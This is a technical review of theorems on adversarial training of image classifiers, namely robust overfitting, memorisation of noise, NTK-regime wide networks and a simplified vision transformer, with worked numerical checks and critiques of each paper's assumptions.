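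Kou and colleagues trained such a network on 20 images with a label-flip rate of 10%. With $\|\mu\|=5$, $\sigma=1$ and $d=100$, the training loss approached zero and the test error reached 10%, the lowest possible. The dimension is below $n^2=400$, so the result held outside the range the theorem covers.

### Robust only near the training images

Adversarially trained image classifiers often have high clean accuracy and almost perfect accuracy on attacked training images, but much lower accuracy on attacked test images. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that networks reach this state because representing it takes much less network capacity than representing real robustness.

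They start from an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clean}}$ that is accurate on clean inputs but vulnerable to attack. They then override its answers near the training inputs:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \tau \text{ of the training input } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If inputs of opposite classes are always more than $2\tau$ apart, balls with different labels never overlap, and $f$ classifies every attacked training example correctly. Outside the balls, $f$ is as accurate and as vulnerable as $f_{\text{clean}}$.

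A ReLU network can approximate this function with a modest number of extra parameters. For each training input $x_i$, it computes the distance to $x_i$ and switches on if that distance is below $\tau$. The parameters needed to compute each distance grow roughly in proportion to the number of input coordinates $D$, so the network needs about $nD$ parameters beyond those of $f_{\text{clean}}$, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, $nD$ is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 154 million.

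By contrast, on some data distributions any ReLU network needs a number of parameters exponential in $D$ to achieve a low robust test error. Li and Li prove this by counting the linear pieces into which a ReLU network can divide the input space. The classes in these distributions are still more than $2\tau$ apart, and a network of moderate size can classify the clean inputs. But these distributions are a worst case, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble them. For the two clouds of points in the linear theory, a single weight vector gives a robust classifier.

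Shi and colleagues' construction also overrides a network near its training inputs, but they start from a network that approximates the true label probabilities and is itself robust. Li and Li's classifier therefore fails because $f_{\text{clean}}$ is vulnerable outside the overridden regions, not because of the overrides. Li and Li's argument also has a gap, because its assumptions permit data so concentrated that the balls cover every likely input. With correct labels, the same construction would then be robust. The argument holds only if the balls miss most of the places where an attack on a new input could succeed, as they probably do for photographs.

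### Three stages of training

An efficient solution need not be the one that training finds. Li and Li therefore analyse adversarial training on patch images with correct labels, one signal patch and several noise patches perpendicular to $\mu$. The attack on each image may change only the signal patch, and only along $\mu$, so the most harmful attack shortens the signal from $\|\mu\|$ to $\|\mu\|-\tau$. The main conditions are that

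- $\|\mu\|$ grows as $d^{a}$ and $\sigma$ shrinks as $d^{-b}$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1 and $a+b>1/2$, so that the signal is much longer than a noise patch;
- the budget is $\tau=\|\mu\|\big(1-1/(\sqrt d\,\text{polylog}\,d)\big)$, where $\text{polylog}\,d$ is a power of $\log d$;
- the number of filters is proportional to $n$, which is polynomial in $d$;
- the training loss is a weighted average of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked ones, with some weight on each.

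With $d=10{,}000$, the attack leaves at most about 1% of the signal. A classifier that used only $\mu$ would still be perfectly robust to this attack, because the noise is perpendicular to the signal and the attack never reverses the signal.

For $q=3$, the network's output is, up to a constant, the sum over filters and patches of $(w^\top x_j)^3$. It learns in three stages.

1. **It learns the signal.** The clean images show the signal at full strength, and the filters' responses to it grow at an accelerating rate until the network classifies clean images correctly.
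2. **Signal learning stalls.** The clean images no longer produce much loss. The attacked images do, but each pushes the filters towards $\mu$ with a strength proportional to $(\|\mu\|-\tau)^3$. With $d=10{,}000$, this is at most about a millionth of the push from a clean image.
3. **It memorises the noise.** The attack leaves the noise patches untouched, so the network can reduce the remaining loss by learning each image's own noise. These responses grow until the network classifies every attacked training image correctly.

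The third stage takes about $n\cdot\text{SNR}^3$ times as long as the first, up to constants. With 1,000 images and an SNR of 2, that is a factor of 8,000, so a network could look well trained long before it starts to memorise. The final network combines a signal response and a noise response:

| Image | Contribution of the signal | Contribution of the noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, clean | order 1, correct | small, random | correct |
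| New, attacked | almost zero | small, random | about half wrong |
| Training, attacked | almost zero | order 1, correct | correct |

Li and Li prove that the clean test error and the robust training error both approach zero, while the robust test error is at least about 50%. All labels in this setting are correct, so memorisation can accompany a failure of robustness even without wrong labels.

The theorem depends heavily on its restricted attack. The noise patches are much shorter than the budget, so an attacker free to change any patch could erase the noise from a training image entirely, and a network that depended on that noise would no longer recognise the image. The theorem also depends on the clean images in the loss. It excludes standard adversarial training, which uses attacked images alone and might expose the network to too little of the signal to complete even the first stage.

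The stated conditions also seem too broad. For example, they allow $\|\mu\|=d^{0.9}$ and $\sigma=d^{-0.9}$, in which case the signal left after the attack still has a much larger norm than a noise patch. The growth-rate comparison used for ordinary training then suggests that the network should learn the signal from the attacked images before it memorises any noise. The three-stage account is convincing only when the attack leaves very little signal compared with the noise.

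### Tests of memorisation

Li and Li simulated the process with 20 training images, each with two 100-dimensional patches, using $\|\mu\|=10$ and $\sigma=1$. Signal learning rose first and levelled off, and noise memorisation followed. The network classified all the training images correctly, with and without an attack. It classified 98.5% of test images correctly without an attack and 17.5% under a PGD attack.

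However, the budget in this simulation was also 10, which lets the attacker erase the signal, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. The simulation illustrates the order in which the network learns, but does not show that the network missed an available robust solution.

Li and Li varied network size in experiments on real images. They adversarially trained small CNNs on MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The three smallest ended up always predicting the same class, with a robust training accuracy of 11.7%, although ordinary training at these sizes gave accurate classifiers. The two larger networks reached robust training accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of $8/255$, making a 34-layer CNN ten times wider raised its robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%.

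This supports the claim that a network needs more capacity to fit attacked examples than clean ones. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images stayed large as the networks grew, but gradually narrowed in the largest ones, so greater capacity does not only increase memorisation.

Li and Li also measured how steeply the loss changes near an image. In trained networks, the loss was flat within the training budget around training images and steep just outside it. This resembles the constructed classifier, but any network that fits attacked examples well should be fairly flat around them. The comparison with test images is stronger evidence of memorisation. During training on CIFAR-10, the steepest slope within the budget fell around training images but rose around test images, so the network was becoming less sensitive only near images it had seen.

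They relate this to a bound on the gap between the robust training and test losses, which is proportional to the average steepness around new inputs times $n^{-1/(D+2)}$. For CIFAR-10, the factor $n^{-1/(D+2)}$ is about 0.996, so the 50,000 training images barely tighten the bound. The bound is too weak to guarantee a small gap, but in the experiments the gap grew with the steepness.

### When adversarial training teaches robust features

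Li and Li posted a first version of the memorisation paper in 2023, then proved an almost opposite result in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024). In the later paper, each class has two useful features instead of one. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture. Every patch contains one of the two features plus random noise, and all labels are correct.

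Let $a$ be the strength of the robust feature and $b$ that of the non-robust one. The $\ell_\infty$ budget $\tau$ is comparable to $b$ but far smaller than $a$, so an attacker can erase the non-robust feature but barely affect the robust one. The network is again a two-layer CNN, with a smoothed ReLU that behaves like $z^3$ for small inputs. The number of filters only has to grow as a power of $\log d$.

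Early in ordinary training, each feature grows at a rate proportional to the cube of its strength, summed over the patches that contain it. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2 and 15 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums are $2^3=8$ and $15\times1^3=15$, so the non-robust feature grows faster. Once it is large enough to fit the training data, the loss is small and the robust feature stops growing. Under the theorem's assumption of a much larger difference between the two sums, ordinary training gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. An attacker can fool the network just by replacing the non-robust features with those of another class.

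Adversarial training starts in the same way. The attack in this theorem is a single gradient step, clipped to the budget, and the step is tiny while the network's weights are small. As the network relies more on the non-robust feature, the gradient grows until the attack is strong enough to erase that feature from the training images, and the network stops learning it. With the simulation's budget of 1.2, the robust feature keeps a strength of at least 0.8 in the attacked images. The network therefore continues to learn it, at a rate proportional to $0.8^3\approx0.5$, and it eventually dominates. In the simulation, robust test accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise.

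According to the theorem, the final network resists every attack within the budget on nearly all new images. This appears too strong. The attacker may change every patch, so it could add another class's robust feature to all of them. In the simulation, this would add $16\times1.2=19.2$ for the wrong class, against 2 for the right one. Because the network sums its responses over patches, it would choose the wrong class. Under the theorem's assumptions, there are enough weak patches for this attack to work in general. The attack used in training does not do this, because it only lowers the score of the correct class. The proof is more persuasive as an account of which features the network learns than as a guarantee of robustness.

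Li and Li also looked for the two kinds of feature in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They built one version of each dataset from the internal features of an ordinarily trained network and another from those of an adversarially trained one. New networks did better on the first version during ordinary training and on the second during adversarial training. This fits the theory, although the test is partly circular because Li and Li defined robust features as those that adversarial training produces.

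### Why the two theorems disagree

The two theorems describe similar networks and correctly labelled images, but differ in how much information the attack leaves:

| | Memorisation theorem (2025) | Robust-feature theorem (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Class information | one signal | a strong, rare feature and a weak, common one |
| Budget | almost the full signal | far below the strong feature |
| What the attack may change | the signal patch, along $\mu$ | every patch, by one gradient step |
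| Number of filters | proportional to $n$ | a power of $\log d$ |
| Robust test error | at least about 50% | claimed to approach zero |

The budget probably matters most. If the attacker in the memorisation theorem could remove only half of the signal, an attacked image would push the filters towards $\mu$ with one-eighth of the full strength instead of a millionth. Every image would still push in this direction, and the remaining signal would still be longer than a noise patch, so the network should learn the signal before the noise. It is less clear that the number of filters matters, since it slows signal learning and memorisation equally in the growth rates above.

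What the network learns also depends on which patches the attacker can change. The memorisation theorem assumes that the attacker cannot change the noise, so the noise becomes the most reliable way to fit attacked images. In the robust-feature theorem, the attack removes the feature that ordinary training prefers. Photographs probably contain some features that survive an attack and others that do not, so a real network could learn robust features first and memorise the remaining images later.

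### How very wide networks can lose their robustness

Both theorems concern networks with one layer of filters. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, study fully connected networks of any depth in the nearly linear NTK regime. They conclude that long adversarial training produces the same network as ordinary training.

For the squared loss, they derive a formula for the network at every time $t$. Let $G$ be the matrix of similarities between training inputs, as measured by the network's kernel, and let $g(x)$ list the similarities between a new input $x$ and the training inputs. Averaged over random starting weights, the output is

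$$f_t(x)=g(x)^\top G^{-1}\big(I-e^{-G\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,y,\qquad \Xi_i(t)=\int_0^t e^{c_i(u)}\,du,$$

where $y$ lists the training labels, $\Xi(t)$ is a diagonal matrix and $c_i(u)$ measures the strength of the attack on example $i$ at time $u$. Ordinary training has the same formula with $c_i=0$, so that $\Xi_i(t)=t$.

The attack therefore only changes how fast the network learns each example. It multiplies the error on example $i$ by $e^{c_i}$, and a larger error produces a larger update. Suppose a training example is unlike any other and has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the attack doubles its error, the network has fitted 86% of its label at $t=1$, compared with 63% under ordinary training. At $t=10$, both figures exceed 99.99%. As training continues, the exponential term vanishes and both networks approach $g(x)^\top G^{-1}y$. Any robustness came from learning some examples more fully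 than others, and this difference disappears. Fu and Wang say this also explains why early stopping preserves robustness.

They restrict this conclusion to small perturbations and suggest that large ones could lead to a different final network, but their formula suggests that exceptions are rarer. Each $\Xi_i(t)$ is at least $t$, so the exponential term still vanishes unless some examples' learning times grow exponentially faster than others'. That never happens if the strength of the attack on each example stays constant, however strong the attack is.

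The form of the attack explains much of the result. The attacker climbs the gradient of the squared loss for a fixed time, starting from the clean input, rather than searching a ball of fixed radius. That gradient is proportional to the error, so once the network fits an example exactly, the attack no longer changes that example, and training continues on effectively clean images. PGD with a random starting point and steps of fixed size does not weaken in this way. The proof also lets the input dimension go to infinity along with the width. It shows that the linear model is accurate for any fixed training time, but the loss of robustness occurs as training time goes to infinity.

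The experiments on image classifiers also suggest memorisation around the training images rather than a return to ordinary training. Attacks on the training images would succeed against an ordinarily trained network, but the widest CIFAR-10 network in Li and Li's 2025 experiments had a robust training accuracy of 99.6%.

Fu and Wang's remedy, Adv-NTK, treats the learning times $\Xi_i$ as adjustable parameters. It builds an infinitely wide network from 10,000 training images, attacks another 2,000 held-out images with PGD, and adjusts the learning times to lower the loss on the attacked images. This resembles early stopping, except that each training example can have its own stopping time for each class.

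The table compares the robust test accuracy of Adv-NTK, a finite network at the end of adversarial training, and an infinitely wide network after ordinary training. All methods used 12,000 training images and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$.

| Network and dataset | Adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
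| CNN, 3 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15.1% | 4.1% | 21.5% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 30.4% | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Adjusting the learning times clearly improves on ordinary training at infinite width. The comparison with adversarial training is less favourable than it looks, because the finite networks had lost some robustness by the end of training. In most of the main CIFAR-10 runs, their robust accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell, and Fu and Wang found that Adv-NTK never beat the best network reached during training. They measured robustness with only ten steps of PGD, so stronger attacks could lower all these figures.

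## The theorem for a simplified vision transformer

The convolutional networks above apply the same filters to every patch and add up the responses, so a background patch can count as much as an informative one. Attention lets a transformer weight the patches unequally. The proof then has to establish that gradient descent gives the informative patch a high weight, even when an attacker perturbs every patch during training.

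### The network and the images

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, analysed ordinary training of the network that Zhang and colleagues later trained adversarially. An image consists of $M$ patches $x_1,\dots,x_M$ of $d$ numbers each, and the network computes

$$f(X)=\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^M\sum_{m=1}^M a_{lm}\,x_m^\top W_V w_O,$$

where $a_{lm}$ is the softmax weight that patch $l$ gives to patch $m$. The sign of $f$ is the predicted class. Training changes $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, starting from small random values, and leaves the vector $w_O$ fixed.

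The formula becomes simpler if we write $v=W_Vw_O$ and let $a_m$ be the average weight that patch $m$ receives from all the patches:

$$f(X)=\sum_{m=1}^M a_m\,v^\top x_m,\qquad \sum_{m=1}^M a_m=1.$$

The output is a weighted average of the patches' responses $v^\top x_m$, and the softmax is the only nonlinear step. The network is shallower than a real vision transformer and also lacks position vectors, the extra classification token and nonlinear layers between attention layers. Zhang and colleagues argue in an appendix that their results extend to a fixed number of parallel attention heads.

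As in the convolutional theory, each image has one signal patch and $M-1$ patches of Gaussian noise. Every label is correct. The signals for the two classes are perpendicular vectors $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, both of length $\|\mu\|$, rather than $\mu$ and $-\mu$. They are $\sqrt2\|\mu\|$ apart instead of $2\|\mu\|$, which makes them easier for an attacker to confuse. The noise is perpendicular to both signals.

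### How attention finds the signal patch

The initial weights are so small that all attention scores are close to zero, and every patch receives an attention weight of about $1/M$. Jiang and colleagues divide training into three stages.

At first only $v$ changes much. Each step adds multiples of the training images' patches to $v$, so the response to $\mu_+$ grows in proportion to $\|\mu\|^2$ and the response to a particular noise patch grows in proportion to $\sigma^2d$. About half of the $n$ images contain $\mu_+$, but only one contains that noise patch. The signal response therefore grows about $\tfrac n2\,\text{SNR}^2$ times as fast as the noise response. With 100 images and a signal patch half as long as a noise patch, this factor is 12.5. This stage ends when the signal response is at least $3M$ times as large as the response to any noise patch.

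Attention then starts to move. For one row of attention weights $a_m$ with scores $s_m$ and responses $r_m=v^\top x_m$, the derivative of the weighted average is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_m}\sum_j a_jr_j=a_m\Big(r_m-\sum_j a_jr_j\Big).$$

In an image of the positive class, training raises the scores of patches with above-average responses and lowers the others. Suppose there are 16 equally weighted patches, with a response of 1 for the signal patch and 0 for the rest. The derivative is about 0.059 for the signal patch and $-0.004$ for each noise patch. As the signal patch gains weight, $v$ learns the signal faster, which in turn strengthens the gradient on the attention scores. By the end of this stage, the signal patch has nearly all the weight in the training images.

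In the last stage, each step has less effect as the training loss falls. The signal response grows only logarithmically, and the loss reaches a target $\epsilon$ after on the order of $1/(\eta\epsilon\|\mu\|^2)$ steps, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Attention is less sharp on new images. The noise patches in the training images have learned to attend to the signal, but a new noise patch is a fresh random vector whose score with the signal averages zero, as Jiang and colleagues point out. If those scores are small, only the signal patch attends strongly to itself, and the other 15 of 16 patches spread their attention evenly. The signal patch then receives an average weight of

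$$\frac1{16}\Big(1+\frac{15}{16}\Big)\approx0.12,$$

about twice what uniform attention would give it. This is enough for clean images, because $v$ responds much more strongly to the signal than to new noise.

### Where benign overfitting ends without an attacker

Jiang and colleagues proved that the training loss reaches $\epsilon$ whether the signal is strong or weak. The test loss approaches zero if $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is at least some constant, and stays above some positive level if $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is at most another constant. The theorems do not specify the two constants, but they must differ, since otherwise both results would apply at the boundary.

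With 16 patches, the first stage of the proof requires $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ to exceed about 6 million. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation with 16 patches and 2 to 20 training images, the boundary between low and high test loss lay near 1,000. Even this figure is high, mainly because the SNR is defined by the weaker noise patches. One noise patch in each image is $5\sqrt M$ times as strong as the others, and they acknowledge that their method relies heavily on this assumption. With 16 patches, this factor is 20, so the boundary measured against the strong patch is at $1{,}000/20^2=2.5$.

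They also trained a transformer with two attention layers on MNIST digits with noise added around the edges. Test loss again fell as the number of images and the SNR increased.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that transformers need fewer examples than convolutional networks when the SNR is below 1. This is true in comparison with Cao and colleagues' convolutional network, whose threshold depends on $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ with $q>2$. Ignoring constants, at an SNR of 0.1 the transformer needs about 100 examples and the convolutional network with $q=3$ needs about 1,000.

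It does not clearly hold against the ordinary ReLU network of Kou and colleagues. In the earlier example with 1,000 images in a million dimensions, the signal at their threshold has an SNR of 0.0056, so $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is only about 0.03. Overfitting there would be harmful under Jiang and colleagues' theorem, but that theorem is about test loss, whereas Kou and colleagues measure errors. A network whose outputs on new images are tiny but have the right sign makes no errors, yet its test loss is about $\log2\approx0.69$. The transformer could therefore have a high test loss and still classify such images correctly.

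Other theorems about attention without an attacker use simpler networks. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single attention head can overfit noisy data benignly after two steps of gradient descent, and that a sufficiently large SNR is necessary and sufficient for benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) also covers wrong labels, which may require the network to select different tokens for different training examples.

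### The result for adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues dropped the strong noise patch and added an attacker who may move every patch by up to $\tau$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. With 16 patches, the whole image can therefore move by $4\tau$. The main conditions, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are that

- the number of columns $d_h$ in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is at least $\max(\text{SNR}^4,\text{SNR}^{-4})\,n^2/\epsilon^2$;
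- the patch dimension $d$ is at least $n^2d_h/\epsilon^2$;
- the number of patches $M$ is a constant, and the number of images $n$ is at least a power of $\log d$;
- the step size and the initial weights are small, and the target loss $\epsilon$ is at most one over a power of $\log d$.

For 100 images, an SNR of 1 and a target loss of 0.01, $d_h$ would have to be about $10^8$ and $d$ about $10^{16}$, whereas a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers.

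The theorem distinguishes two ranges of the budget:

| | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Size of $\tau$ | up to order $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ | above that, up to order $\|\mu\|$ |
| Attention | learns to favour the signal patch | stays close to $1/M$ for every patch |
| Required $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ | at least a constant | at least of order $1/\epsilon$ |
| Training steps | of order $1/(\eta\epsilon\|\mu\|^2)$ | $M$ times as many |

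With uniform attention, $f$ is a linear function of the average patch, and the requirement on $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is stricter, about 100 for a target loss of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the network fails when this requirement is not met, and they do not give an adversarial version of Jiang and colleagues' theorem on harmful overfitting.

In both ranges, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-1/d$ the robust training loss reaches $\epsilon$, while

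$$\text{clean test error}\le\exp(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2),$$

$$\text{robust test error}\le\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant $C$. Since $d\cdot\text{SNR}^2=\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$, the bounds depend on the length of the signal relative to the noise in a single coordinate. If $\|\mu\|=10\sigma$, the exponent on clean images is $-100C$, however many dimensions the noise has.

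The exponent for convolutional and fully connected networks was a constant times $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d)$, which equals $\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$ multiplied by $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$. It therefore agrees with the transformer's exponent when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is 1. When $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ is larger, the transformer's clean bound is probably loose. The noise is perpendicular to both signals, so a new noise patch can affect the output only through the training noise that $v$ has memorised, and this effect matters less as $n$ grows.

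For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the conditions above apply to $\tau\sqrt d$ instead of $\tau$, so the permitted change per coordinate is very small when $d$ is large.

### Why a small attack leaves attention intact

The factor $\log d_h$ comes from the softmax. An attention score is a product of two terms, one for each patch, so an attack that lengthens the signal patch by a fraction $\tau/\|\mu\|$ raises its score with itself by a fraction of about $2\tau/\|\mu\|$. While attention forms, the scores grow to at most order $\log d_h$. So if $\tau$ is below a small multiple of $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, an attack can change a score by only a small constant and its attention weight by only a constant factor.

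For example, if $d_h=10^8$ and the largest score is $\tfrac12\log d_h\approx9.2$, a budget of $0.054\|\mu\|$ changes that score by about 1, which multiplies or divides its exponential by about 2.7. The proof requires a somewhat smaller change because it assumes that the largest and smallest weights an attack can produce differ by a factor of at most $e/2\approx1.36$.

The attack also makes the signal harder for $v$ to learn. The noise patches start out perpendicular to the signal, but an attacker can add a signal component to them, and can do so in every image at once. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting inner products by about $\|\mu\|\tau+\tau^2$ and the remaining strength of the signal from below by $(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2$. With many images, the argument for the first stage works only if the second quantity is larger. Writing $\tau=r\|\mu\|$, this means

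$$(1-r)^2>r+r^2,$$

or $r<1/3$. The proof also requires $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ to exceed $60M^2$, which is 15,360 for 16 patches. Once $v$ favours the signal, attention and $v$ reinforce each other much as in ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues bound the robust test error by comparing the output on a new image with the most an attack can subtract from it. Moving a patch by $\tau$ changes its response by at most $\tau\|v\|$. The attention weights sum to one, so moving all the patches lowers the output by at most $\tau\|v\|$, apart from the effect of any change in the weights. The network makes an error only if this reduction and the random response to the noise patches together exceed the signal.

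Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a training budget below about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$. This is hard to apply because $\|\mu\|$ is unknown for photographs, and people normally choose the budget based on the attacks they want the model to withstand.

### How much robustness the attention weight buys

A simple calculation shows how the attention weight affects robustness. Suppose the attention weights are fixed and the signal patch has weight $a$. The best choice of $v$ points from $\mu_-$ towards $\mu_+$. If $v$ has length 1, its response to $\mu_+$ is

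$$\frac{(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\mu_+}{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|}=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt2},$$

and its response to the noise is zero. The output on a clean image of the positive class is therefore $a\|\mu\|/\sqrt2$. The attacker moves every patch by $\tau$ against $v$, which lowers the output by exactly $\tau$. The network withstands the attack if

$$\tau<\frac{a\|\mu\|}{\sqrt2}.$$

| Attention with 16 patches | Weight $a$ | Largest budget |
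|---|---|---|
| Entirely on the signal patch | 1 | $0.71\|\mu\|$ |
| Only the signal patch attends to the signal | 0.12 | $0.086\|\mu\|$ |
| Uniform | 1/16 | $0.044\|\mu\|$ |

Attention weight on a noise patch reduces robustness because the attacker can perturb that patch, even though an unperturbed noise patch contributes nothing to the output. With uniform attention, 15 of the 16 patches carry no information about the class, but each gives the attacker as much influence as the signal patch does.

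The middle row corresponds to the above estimate for new images. Attention that is almost perfectly focused on the training images may therefore only double robustness on new ones, not multiply it by 16. An attacker who also manipulates the attention weights could do more damage than the table accounts for, except in the uniform case, where the scores are too small to matter.

This does not undermine the theorem's conclusion for small budgets. Since $M$ is fixed while $\log d_h$ grows, $\tau/\|\mu\|$ eventually falls below every limit in the table. For the same reason, the factor $(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2$ in the robust bound tends to 1 in this range, so it makes little difference.

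### The largest budget any classifier can withstand

Zhang and colleagues also prove that every classifier has a robust test error of at least 25% once $\tau\ge\|\mu\|$. Their attacker replaces the signal patch with zeros, which removes all the information about the class. The same attack actually forces an error of at least 50%, because it makes the two classes indistinguishable, as in Wang and colleagues' lower bound.

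A smaller budget is enough to merge the classes. The midpoint between $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ lies at a distance of

$$\frac{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|}2=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71\|\mu\|$$

from each. An attacker with this budget can move the signal patch to the midpoint in every image and leave the noise alone. Every classifier then has a robust test error of at least 50%, however it was trained. The limit of $\|\mu\|$ would be right for opposite signals, as in Wang and colleagues' data, but not for perpendicular ones.

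The upper bound therefore cannot hold up to $\tau=\|\mu\|$ with a fixed $C$ and a strong signal. At $\tau=0.8\|\mu\|$, the bound is $\exp(-0.04\,C\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2)$, which tends to zero as the signal grows, but the true error is at least one half. For the bound to be valid at $\tau=\|\mu\|/\sqrt2$, $C\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$ would have to be at most about 8.1. But $C$ also appears in the bound on clean error, so that bound could then never fall below about 0.03%, no matter how strong the signal. "Up to order $\|\mu\|$" is best read as up to $c\|\mu\|$ for some $c$ below 0.71.

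With uniform attention, $c$ must be much smaller. For a linear function of the average patch, the robust test error is at least 50% at a budget of $\|\mu\|/(M\sqrt2)$ for every choice of $v$. With 16 patches, this limit is $0.044\|\mu\|$. The paper's final bound does not reflect this limit because the proof first multiplies the attack by $M$ and then drops the factor. For this network, the range of budgets that Zhang and colleagues describe as "almost tight" is too large by a factor of about 23.

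The network could not fit the attacked training images at such budgets either. If the two classes are equally common in the training set, uniform attention can fit every attacked image only if

$$\tau<\frac{\|\mu\|}{M}\sqrt{\frac12+\frac{M-1}{n\cdot\text{SNR}^2}}$$

approximately, where the last term reflects what the network can gain by memorising noise. For 16 patches and $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2=100$, the limit is about $0.05\|\mu\|$.

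The larger-budget case can therefore hold only for budgets between about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$ and $\|\mu\|/(M\sqrt2)$. If the unstated constant in the lower limit is 1, no budget falls in this range for 16 patches unless $d_h$ exceeds about 6.7 billion.

### Does a larger attack keep attention uniform?

The proof that attention stays uniform also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues compare how much one training step raises an attention score with how much an attack can change it. Because the attack has the larger effect, they conclude that the score stays bounded. But the attacker starts again from the clean image at every step, whereas the weight updates accumulate, so a thousand small updates could together outweigh an attack much larger than any one of them.

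A smaller step size shrinks each update without weakening the attack, so the argument's comparison would also show that attention cannot learn under small budgets. That contradicts the first half of the theorem.

The assumptions about the budget are also inconsistent. The proof for larger budgets reuses the first stage of the small-budget proof, which requires $\tau$ to be less than about $\|\mu\|/3$. It then assumes that $\tau$ is almost equal to $\|\mu\|$, a budget that lets the attacker merge the two classes. An attack may still prevent attention from learning in practice, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments.

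### What the theorem leaves out by using correct labels

Because all the labels are correct, this setting does not meet Wang and colleagues' full definition of benign overfitting. For small perturbation budgets, the network can also fit the training data with little memorisation. In the proof, its responses to the training noise stay bounded while its response to the signal grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so the robust training loss becomes small mainly because the network has learned the right rule.

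Wrong labels would make the problem harder. Take two training images with the same signal patch, one of them mislabelled. To fit both, the network has to tell them apart by their noise. Two noise patches typically lie $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so an attacker with a budget of $\sigma\sqrt{d/2}$ can move each pair to its midpoint. The two images are then identical but have opposite labels, and no classifier can fit both. Since $\sigma\sqrt d=\|\mu\|/\text{SNR}$, fitting wrong labels under attack requires approximately

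$$\tau<\frac{0.71\,\|\mu\|}{\text{SNR}}.$$

At an SNR of 10, the limit is $0.071\|\mu\|$. So although a strong signal makes the correct rule easier to learn, it makes wrong labels harder to fit under an attack whose size is a fixed fraction of $\|\mu\|$. In the linear theory, each example's noise vector was much longer than the signal vector, so the attacker could not erase the differences between training examples as easily.

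The theorem also does not show that adversarial training improves robustness. For small perturbation budgets, the proof relies on adversarial training staying close to ordinary training, and Zhang and colleagues do not bound the robust error of a transformer trained on clean images. Such a transformer might be about as robust on this data.

### Is the transformer faster to train?

Zhang and colleagues say their transformer needs far fewer training steps than Wang and colleagues' fully connected network. They give a minimum of order $n\max(\text{SNR}^2,\text{SNR}^{-4})$ steps for the transformer, compared with $d^2/(\|\mu\|^2\epsilon^2)$ for the fully connected network.

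The figure for the transformer omits a factor. The number of steps is of order $1/(\eta\epsilon\|\mu\|^2)$, and the largest permitted step size $\eta$ depends on $d_h$, which itself has to grow as $1/\epsilon^2$. Substituting these conditions gives

$$\frac{n\max(\text{SNR}^2,\text{SNR}^{-4})}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For 100 images, an SNR of 1 and a target loss of 0.01, this is about a million steps instead of 100.

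Most of the remaining difference comes from the step sizes that the two proofs allow. Wang and colleagues require a step size of at most $1/(Cd^2)$, which produces the $d^2$ in their training time. If we multiply the number of steps by the step size, the transformer needs a total of order $1/(\epsilon\|\mu\|^2)$ and the fully connected network at most $1/(\epsilon^2\|\mu\|^2)$. The extra $1/\epsilon$ arises because Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the loss falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, and their network may well train faster. Neither paper proves that one architecture learns faster than the other on the same data.

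The claim that focused attention trains $M$ times as fast as uniform attention, by contrast, probably understates the advantage. The theorem treats $M$ as a constant, so its order-of-magnitude estimates ignore factors of $M$. But we can calculate the effect if we ignore the noise and the attack. When the signal patch has weight $a$, each step raises the signal response of $v$ by an amount proportional to $a$, and the output contains that response multiplied by $a$ again. The output therefore grows at a rate proportional to $a^2$. Uniform attention has $a = 1/M$, so it slows training by a factor of $M^2$, or 256 for 16 patches.

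The proof gets $M$ because it stops when the signal response reaches about $\log(1/\epsilon)$, before uniform attention divides it by $M$. With 16 patches and a target loss of 0.01, the signal response would be about 4.6 but the output only 0.29, so the training loss would be about 0.56.

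## Experiments that test the vision transformer theorem

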